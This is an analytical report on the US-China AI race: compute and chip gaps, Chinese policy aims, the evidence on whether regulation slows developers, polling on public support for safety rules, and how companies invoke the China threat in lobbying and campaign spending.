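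The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks the American lead over China, previously three to six months, is now growing to nine. Chinese companies had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models as training data, and in November Washington and the American laboratories acted against all three. If he is right, the change should show up in test scores during 2027.

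### Chips, data centers and money

Companies can imitate each other's models, but large data centers are hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia.

1. They counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. One whole zone had too few cooling towers to house powerful AI chips, so they left it out.
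2. They looked for signs that the remaining buildings were running, such as water vapor and the colored blurs that moving fans leave in an image. Three of the four finished buildings were.
3. They used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.
4. They converted these into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 does about 2.5 times.

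Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure is only about 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

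Comparisons of whole countries, rather than single sites, put China at between a twenty-fifth and almost half of the American total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers building by building. Abiri gives investment figures from Stanford University's AI Index.

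| Measure | China | United States | China as a share of the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 | about 10% | 72% | about 14% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips made in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | under 4% | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of all data centers, 2026 | over 24 GW | 56 GW | about 43% | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $9.3 billion | $109 billion | about 9% | Abiri |
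| AI revenue | six leading firms | OpenAI and Anthropic | about 10% | Epoch AI |

Comparing chipmakers makes China look weaker than it is, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One clue to the smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Even with the smuggled chips, the median figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than twice what Colossus 2 alone holds now.

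The data-center figures overstate the resources devoted to AI because they also count ordinary websites and storage. The private investment figures leave out the Chinese state's money, so they understate China's total spending.

American export controls are one cause of China's shortage of AI chips, and Huawei is unlikely to end it soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027 even on generous assumptions. The main bottleneck is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

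China leads in electricity, and its rapid building of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It will need the power, since RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and be harder to run together.

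A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power can be only months behind, partly because of better methods and the use of American models' outputs. Training a model also takes only part of a country's computing power, and the rest runs models for users. RAND therefore warns that two countries can have nearly equal models while one can put ten times as many AI workers to use.

### What Beijing says it wants

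China may be trying to build the most capable AI in the world, or it may mainly want to spread good-enough AI through its economy. In the second case, it could be behind on capability without being in a race.

China's published plans focus mostly on the economy. The AI+ Initiative, which the cabinet issued in August 2025, sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI applications: above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The initiative does not mention AGI, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions it cautiously. But some Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, say they are trying to build it.

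Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) challenges the idea that the United States and China are in a zero-sum AI race. As Abiri reports, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls China's 2023 rules on generative AI "quite heavy-handed" and cites analysts in China who warn that they may slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. A government that cared only about speed would probably not have written such rules. But a government can want both political control and world leadership, and several things suggest that Beijing does compete to develop the most advanced AI.

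- September 2026: The industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. Counted as Epoch AI counts Horinger, the target equals about 60 such sites, and it would take twice as many if the ministry uses a more precise kind of arithmetic. Hart also mentions a reported DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 new Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. The outlet is a minor one, so these figures need confirmation.
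- April 2025: Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was leading a new technological revolution and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software.
- February 2025: The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

If Hart is right, the computing target is the most telling evidence of Beijing's aims, because data centers cost far more than speeches. Yet $532 billion over five years is about $106 billion a year, little more than a third of American private investment in 2025. A large stock of chips would also be as useful for the AI+ Initiative as for a push for AGI. Beijing made clear in its 2017 plan that it wants to be a leading AI power, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether it is trying to reach AGI before the United States. OpenAI went beyond this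 evidence in 2025 when it described the Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". Chinese technology leaders were playing down their prospects in January 2026, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

### Whether leads last

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is an AI race, and asks whether dropping rules would help a country in one. He thinks the argument for dropping them needs three premises, all of which he rejects: that leads last, that rules slow developers considerably, and that speed adds more to security than oversight does.

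One argument that leads in AI do not last draws on Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. These gaps narrowed while the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China.

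Abiri's explanation is that knowledge spreads and costs fall sharply. The price of using a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years. Developers openly released nearly two-thirds of the new foundation models of 2023, and 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China.

Test scores converge partly because no model can score above 100 percent. The leader stalls near the top of an old test while others catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with this by using different tests for each period and setting that period's best result to 100. By this method, DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier.

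Chinese companies keep reaching the level American companies held a few months before, but by then American companies have advanced further, so the short American lead has persisted. Those few months would matter most if AI did much of the work of building its successors, because the leader would then have better AI systems doing the research.

Abiri answers that a leader would struggle to keep its system to itself, since Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023 and a rival could steal a more advanced model too. This is a good answer, although a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run far fewer copies of the stolen model. He also argues that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. That comparison is weaker, because AI might help design better AI and nerve gas has no such use.

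In a defensive version of the race argument, a country drops its rules only to avoid falling behind. This version does not depend on a lead lasting. But if rivals can close a gap in months, the United States could too, which makes falling behind for a while less frightening.

### Whether rules slow developers

Most of Abiri's evidence on regulation and innovation comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to authorization by 40 percent, and companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the typical review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992.

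Both cases show that a well-run regulator is faster than a slow one, but the race argument compares rules with no rules. The investment figure is also misleading, because companies that finish a sandbox were probably promising to begin with. Another study that Abiri cites found that funding for participants increased by 15 percent.

He considers environmental regulation his best example. He writes that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that it drives innovation, and that California's rule requiring carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles helped create Tesla. The economists behind the "Porter hypothesis" argue that a well-designed standard can prompt enough innovation to more than cover the cost of compliance.

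This counters the claim that regulation always ruins an industry, but it may not carry over to frontier AI. A testing rule mainly creates a market for tests, rather than for a new product as a clean-car rule does. Carmakers also had years to adjust, and a gain that takes a decade to arrive doesn't help in a race that people measure in months. A review cited in Abiri's footnotes found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which is a more modest claim than his and probably safer to apply to AI.

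The legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets, and much less to its digital rules. She accepts that those rules have real costs, especially for small companies.

Abiri offers little evidence about AI itself. He cites IBM's report that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but a company's account of its own program is weak evidence about binding safety rules. He also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey concerned digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies, not AI.

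Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive. By his figures, the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most. In China, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they assessed its security. Abiri uses this example to show that Chinese developers are regulated too. But it also supports the opposing argument, because six months is about twice the lag that Raschka measured, so a single slow approval could delay a company by more than the entire lead.

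The delay affected the public release, however, and Baidu could presumably keep developing its model meanwhile. Chinese approvals also got faster. Once companies knew what documents to file, most leading models cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. So how much a safety rule slows a company depends heavily on whether it stops the company from training a model or only from selling it, and on how quickly officials act.

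### Whether speed makes a country safer

Abiri tests the security premise over three periods. In the near term, he worries about fakes and cyberattacks. In May 2023, a fabricated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Governments can require labels that record a file's origin, make platforms disclose how they recommend content, and hold companies liable for foreseeable harm. Over the next one to three years, the danger is that AI will help people make biological weapons, and the remedies include testing models before release and screening DNA orders. In the long run, he fears AGI that nobody controls. He argues that in each period deregulation removes the tools that would reduce the danger.

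This argument is persuasive for the dangers Abiri picks, since speeding up American laboratories does nothing to stop faked videos. But he gives much less attention to the danger that concerns supporters of racing, which is what China could do to the United States with better AI. He also relies on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which China steals an American model and both sides speed up. A scenario can show how a disaster might happen, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is.

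His evidence that the gaps are closing fast creates another problem for his argument. If Chinese open models match American ones within months, an American rule on what models may do protects Americans only for those months, because a terrorist can then download the Chinese model. Rules on DNA suppliers and social media platforms are less affected, since they apply whichever country's model someone used. The closing gaps are therefore a better argument for agreeing on rules with China than for testing only American models, although such tests would still give defenders a few months to prepare.

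Still, Abiri does not have to be right about every premise. As the formal models showed, a safety rule can be worth having even when it lets a rival get ahead, if it lowers the risk of disaster enough.

### Unreleased models and secret programs

Test scores cover only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true gap is wider than 93 days if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, and narrower if Chinese companies hold theirs back for longer.

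Satellite images show how much power a building can use, but not what the computers inside are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to estimate how much computing power each use in China needs. The hardest uses to estimate were surveillance, work close to the military, recommendation systems and unknown uses, which together made up about 32 percent of the total. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless it makes suppliers identify their customers. Even published estimates of the size of the country's data centers differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

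A secret Chinese program to build a frontier model from scratch would need many chips, so China's chip shortage limits how large such a program could be. A program that started from stolen American weights would need far fewer and could fit inside an ordinary-looking data center.

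## Surveys and experiments on public support for racing and for regulation

Fear of a rival could shape AI policy through voters. If people want fewer rules when they hear that China is catching up, an elected government has a reason to deregulate even if its experts disagree. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early experiment on how Americans respond to talk of an AI race. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for them in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT and the first broad American limits on selling AI chips to China.

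### The 2018 experiment

All participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, weapons and other uses. A control group read nothing more, while each of the other groups read one further message.

- The nationalist message reported that some American military and technology leaders wanted much more spending on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who called China's effort a "21st Century Manhattan Project".
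- The war message warned that the two countries might rush out military AI that they could not understand or control, and that an accident could involve nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who thought competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about accidents, then quoted Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but thought that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

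People then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The answers on military investment were as follows.

| Message | People | Agreed | Disagreed |
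|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% |
| War | 493 | 46% | 20% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% |

Only the war message had a clear effect, and it was small. The share of people who agreed with military investment fell by three percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe report that the message cut agreement by 27 percent, but that is the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with people who answered "I don't know" given the overall average score.

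Even this small effect may not be reliable. The war and common-humanity messages began with an identical paragraph, yet only one changed people's answers. Musk's line about a world war may explain the difference, but it may also have been luck, because testing three messages on two statements gave six chances for a result to stand out.

The nationalist message is closer to the race argument, and it did not increase support for military investment. But the control group had also just read about an arms race with China, so the experiment compared ways of talking about the race and could not show how people respond when they first hear of it. Neither statement mentioned rules for AI developers, except for common safety standards as one example of cooperation.

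People also hardly treated the two policies as alternatives. Support for more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China, with a correlation of −0.05.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have varied whether people read about China and then measured their support for safety regulation, so the central claim about public opinion, that fear of China makes people want fewer rules, is untested. Researchers could test it cheaply by asking half of a sample whether they want stricter rules even if AI develops more slowly, and the other half whether they want stricter rules even if China takes the lead. The difference between the two groups' answers would be the effect of mentioning China.

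In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, one of several related studies, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation, so a short text can change opinion on AI rules, at least for the duration of a survey.

*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* reports an experiment that varied mention of the rivalry among Chinese internet users. Researchers reminded some of them of the AI competition with the United States, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, probably because of nationalism. The race argument relies on this kind of reaction, in which people accept less protection to help their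 own country. But sharing one's own data differs greatly from wanting a government to drop its safety rules, and American voters may react differently.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 U.S. adults in July and August 2025 for *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents read briefings with arguments for and against several proposals, including a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that limits on the United States and its allies could give their enemies an advantage, but 74 percent favored the treaty in the end.

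The same people were asked about AI that makes decisions about things such as loans, hiring and medical care. Majorities were receptive to the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, but 79 percent wanted such programs to pass a government test before use. So people can take the race argument seriously and still reject its conclusion. The survey doesn't show how many people the argument persuades, since everyone also read the arguments on the other side. Support for the weapons treaty had been 81 percent in 2024.

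In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The concern that China won't be bound can therefore be an argument for a treaty as well as for deregulation, though a few focus groups cannot show how common this view is.

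### Wanting both leadership and strict rules

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 people rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. Of these, 37 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose at least 6. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 percent chose 10.

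Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted on June 22–28, 2026. Forty-three percent said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54 percent to 34 percent), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

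RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top national priority, but its survey questions don't fully support that conclusion. Neither RAND nor Pew asked what people would give up for AI leadership, and someone who rates leadership 10 out of 10 might rate safety 10 as well.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79 percent of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, as Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. These figures imply that at least 59 percent of adults held both views. Only 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer such rules.

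Gallup's question did not name China, but the polling company Change Research named it in a survey of 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). In March 2025, the company had asked about a milder consequence, that American firms would become less competitive globally. A majority in each party chose stricter rules in that survey, and a majority of all voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

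In April 2026 more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, but supporters fell short of a majority. Naming China may have reduced Republican support for the rules. But a year had passed and the wording had changed in other ways, so the comparison only hints at what a proper experiment might find.

People might want both AI leadership and strict rules for several reasons. The simplest is that they rank their goals, and a survey question about only one goal doesn't measure that ranking. A February 2026 Change Research survey of 1,741 voters, which asked about daily life rather than China, suggests why safety might rank higher. Seventy percent expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected a change for the worse than for the better.

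Others may doubt that rules would make the United States lose its lead, or prefer to protect the lead by holding China back. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 72 percent of Republicans supported export controls on AI, compared with 61 percent of Democrats, although Republicans are usually more hostile to regulation. For these voters, competition with China is a reason to support more regulation of this kind.

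Many people also don't think the United States leads in AI. Pew Research Center found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. In a poll of more than 18,000 people, clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries put China ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. The United States is ahead, however, in tests of models and counts of chips. Warnings about losing the lead may mean little to people who think it has already gone, or may make them keener to catch up. None of these polls measured which reaction is more common.

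### How wording changes the answer

In American polls, support for faster AI development or fewer rules ranges from 8 to 35 percent, and much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The AI Policy Institute found the lowest figure in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the highest, from a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies that showed respondents a quotation from David Sacks without his name. An older AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans, conducted in June 2024 and reported by TIME, named China in the question.

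| Option for speed or fewer rules | Support | Alternative | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, with users responsible for illegal acts | 8% | Mandatory safety and security standards | 78% | AI Policy Institute |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer safety rules | 9% | Keep the rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Vigers and Lall |
| Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 23% | Use the American advantage to stop any country from building it, through safety restrictions and tests | 50% | TIME |
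| Help American companies win by removing "red tape" | 35% | Disagree with that statement | 21% | Toscano and Stone |

Sacks's statement drew the most support, but it is the only one that doesn't weigh speed against anything else. It doesn't mention safety, and few people like red tape. The 8 percent figure is misleading in the other direction, because hardly anyone wants a powerful technology to have no regulation, and the alternative promised to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons. The 2024 question mentioned China, but respondents could choose caution without accepting second place, because that option also assumed that the United States was ahead.

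The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation. Responses can also depend on the alternative offered. 57 percent chose to ban local data centers when the other option was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 38 percent chose the ban when the other option was to allow them with guardrails.

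The institute campaigns for caution in AI, so its questions may favor oversight. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is concerned with American competitiveness, so the 80 percent support for keeping safety rules is less likely to come from a slanted question. The exact figures in all these polls are not very reliable, but every poll that made people choose between safety and speed found more support for safety.

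Preemption, which people in Washington have often justified with the race argument, is even less popular. Only 16 percent of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

Toscano and Stone tested whether such views might affect votes. They told each person that a candidate in their district held a particular position on AI, and randomly varied the position and whether the candidate was a Democrat or a Republican. Supporting company liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state AI laws tended to hurt candidates, though Republicans nationally were fairly neutral on such limits. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's reports of how they would vote too literally.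 Their institute had campaigned against such limits.

### Opinion in China and Europe

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

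Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. People in China leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents were nonetheless among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, and wanted the government to be in charge of it.

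People in Germany, Britain, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules, while people in China preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Rivalry could explain this pattern if it makes people less willing to share control, but people in large countries may instead be more confident that their countries can make rules alone. The proposals did not mention a rival, so the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

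American opinion on this also depends on the options a survey offers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller survey of 400 American voters and 120 AI experts. More than half of each group wanted international treaties, international organizations and nongovernmental groups to manage the risks of advanced AI. The alternatives were companies and national governments, neither of which Americans trust much.

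Other evidence from China is thin. In a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation in 2024, 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm. The students also favored government regulation and leaned toward cooperation with the United States. They may one day help make policy, but they are not typical of the country. A Lawfare article warns against taking Chinese public acceptance of AI at face value, because people there form their views without free access to information. There seems to be no poll in China or Europe in which people had to choose between strict rules and keeping up with a rival.

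### What officials think

Surveys of officials would be more useful than surveys of voters, who do not write AI policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports the main one, which polled 524 local elected officials in the United States in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 percent to 74 percent between the two years, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Politicians in Washington were talking more about a race with China during the same period. If that talk made local officials warier of regulation, other factors outweighed its effect.

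Local officials, however, have no say over export controls or federal safety law. No comparable survey appears to have asked members of Congress, or senior officials in any government, to weigh safety rules against falling behind China. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, higher education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other people did. National politicians mostly come from this group, so they may be somewhat more open to the race argument than their voters are.

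The polls are good evidence against the idea that voters demand deregulation because they fear China. They cannot show why a government loosens its rules anyway. Its leaders may fear China more than the public does, or they may be listening to companies that lobby against the rules. They may also expect not to suffer politically for ignoring opinion on AI. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, reported by Balara (2026), 77 percent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. People readily call a problem urgent when a pollster asks about it alone, and a politician will want to know whether it matters more to them than prices or health care.

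## Studies of who uses the race argument and for what

American companies, but not American voters, have been demanding fewer AI rules for fear of China. The companies have also cited China to ask for military contracts, cheaper training data and chip policies that contradict one another. Several groups of researchers have traced these requests through speeches, filings, hearings and advertisements.

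The study that deals most directly with companies is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim follow the argument from 2017 to 2025. Liu presented much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The sources include congressional testimony, company submissions, essays, advertisements and press reports of what officials said in private. Four groups stand out in Liu's account:

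- consumer technology companies facing regulation, such as Meta
- defense contractors, such as Palantir and Scale AI
- people in companies, think tanks and the Biden administration who expected AGI soon and wanted to keep China from reaching it first
- investors and companies close to the second Trump administration, which mostly want fewer rules and more exports

This history relies on examples, so it can show that a company used the argument and what the company wanted, but not how common the argument is. A company that fought a bill without mentioning China would not appear in it.

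### How the argument spread

American technology and defense circles immediately noticed China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, and technology companies soon made use of it. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind competitors with different rules. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. The contrast looks bad for him, although China had published its plan between the two events.

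Defense contractors wanted more government action. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. This seems inconsistent with private investment, which was more than ten times higher in the United States than in China in 2024, but he may have meant military spending. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The contractors gained from the alarm, but Transformer does not show that their warnings caused the increase.

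The press quickly took up the phrase "AI arms race". *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney's study in *Big Data & Society*, cites a count by three other researchers, who found that a Google search for the phrase gave fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018. Google's totals are crude, and some of those pages must have been attacking the phrase, but growth that large is probably real.

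McInerney collected articles in 2022 and 2023 through daily Google alerts for eight phrases, such as "China US AI competition" and "China antitrust US". She picked out the relevant ones by headline and studied their language, concentrating on American media. She found that the articles often described a clash between two civilizations rather than a dispute between two governments. The articles also drew on older stereotypes of Asians as devious and good with machines, which Americans had applied to Japan in the 1980s, when they feared its carmakers.

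She connects this language to the treatment of people of Chinese descent as agents of the Chinese state. Her example is the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, which looked for spies in American research institutions. It began early in the period she covers, so AI coverage probably reflected the same suspicion rather than causing it. Her search terms would miss articles about AI policy that never mention China, so she describes race rhetoric but does not measure its share of the debate.

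Witnesses in Congress sometimes used China's heavy regulation as an argument against regulating AI in America. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia AI, warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place" and argued that America should avoid a heavy, state-driven approach because China had one. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had argued that America should not regulate because China's rules were different and its companies would get ahead. Both arguments could be right about different rules, but if China's approach counts against American regulation whether it is light or heavy, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the facts about China.

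### Filings, advertisements and campaign money

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House on what became the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. According to Transformer, the company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centers faster, increase government use of AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data. A Chinese threat might be a good reason to build data centers faster. It is a weaker reason to loosen copyright limits unless they really hold American models back, and OpenAI has an interest in officials believing that they do because it faces copyright lawsuits.

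Trump had already made "global AI dominance" national policy that January, and his officials had asked for comments on how to achieve it. Anyone who wanted something from them had a reason to use their vocabulary. The submission is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI thought would persuade the White House, but poor evidence that the White House got the idea from OpenAI.

Other campaigns took the race argument to the public. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, opposing California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety. The site urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor later vetoed the bill. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements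 about the race. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

By the 2026 midterm elections, the race argument had much more money behind it. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates favorable to AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere.

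Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* recounts a spring 2026 WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) describes the group, Build American AI, as a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future. The Chinese Communist Party runs that outlet and has an interest in the story, but the article retells WIRED's reporting.

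Around the same time, some campaigners began to treat domestic critics of AI as tools of China. Kelly claimed that China was using propaganda in "a co-ordinated push" against American data centers, and conservatives criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI risk with two Chinese scientists. Experts told Semafor that China was unlikely to be driving the backlash in any meaningful way, since its state media usually amplify disputes Americans have already started.

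Campaign money makes it harder to tell whether the race argument causes legislators to drop bills. A legislator who drops a bill after a super PAC threatens to spend against it may fear losing an election, whether or not anyone involved is worried about China. Public support for safety rules also suggests that the advertisements had not persuaded many people, though they could still have frightened candidates.

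### One race, opposite policies

People who invoke the race agree that America must win but ask for very different things. All the requests below appear in Transformer.

| Who invokes the race | What they asked for | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | Sales to China |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Defense contracts |
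| OpenAI | Faster data-center building and freer use of copyrighted data | Lower costs and legal risk |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No SB 1047 | Fewer duties for companies it invests in |
| Meta, through the American Edge Project | No patchwork of state laws | Fewer duties for its own models |

Export controls on chips are the clearest case of opposing sides using the race argument. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, and called for tighter controls. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks agreed with Nvidia while he was at the White House. He preferred to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own.

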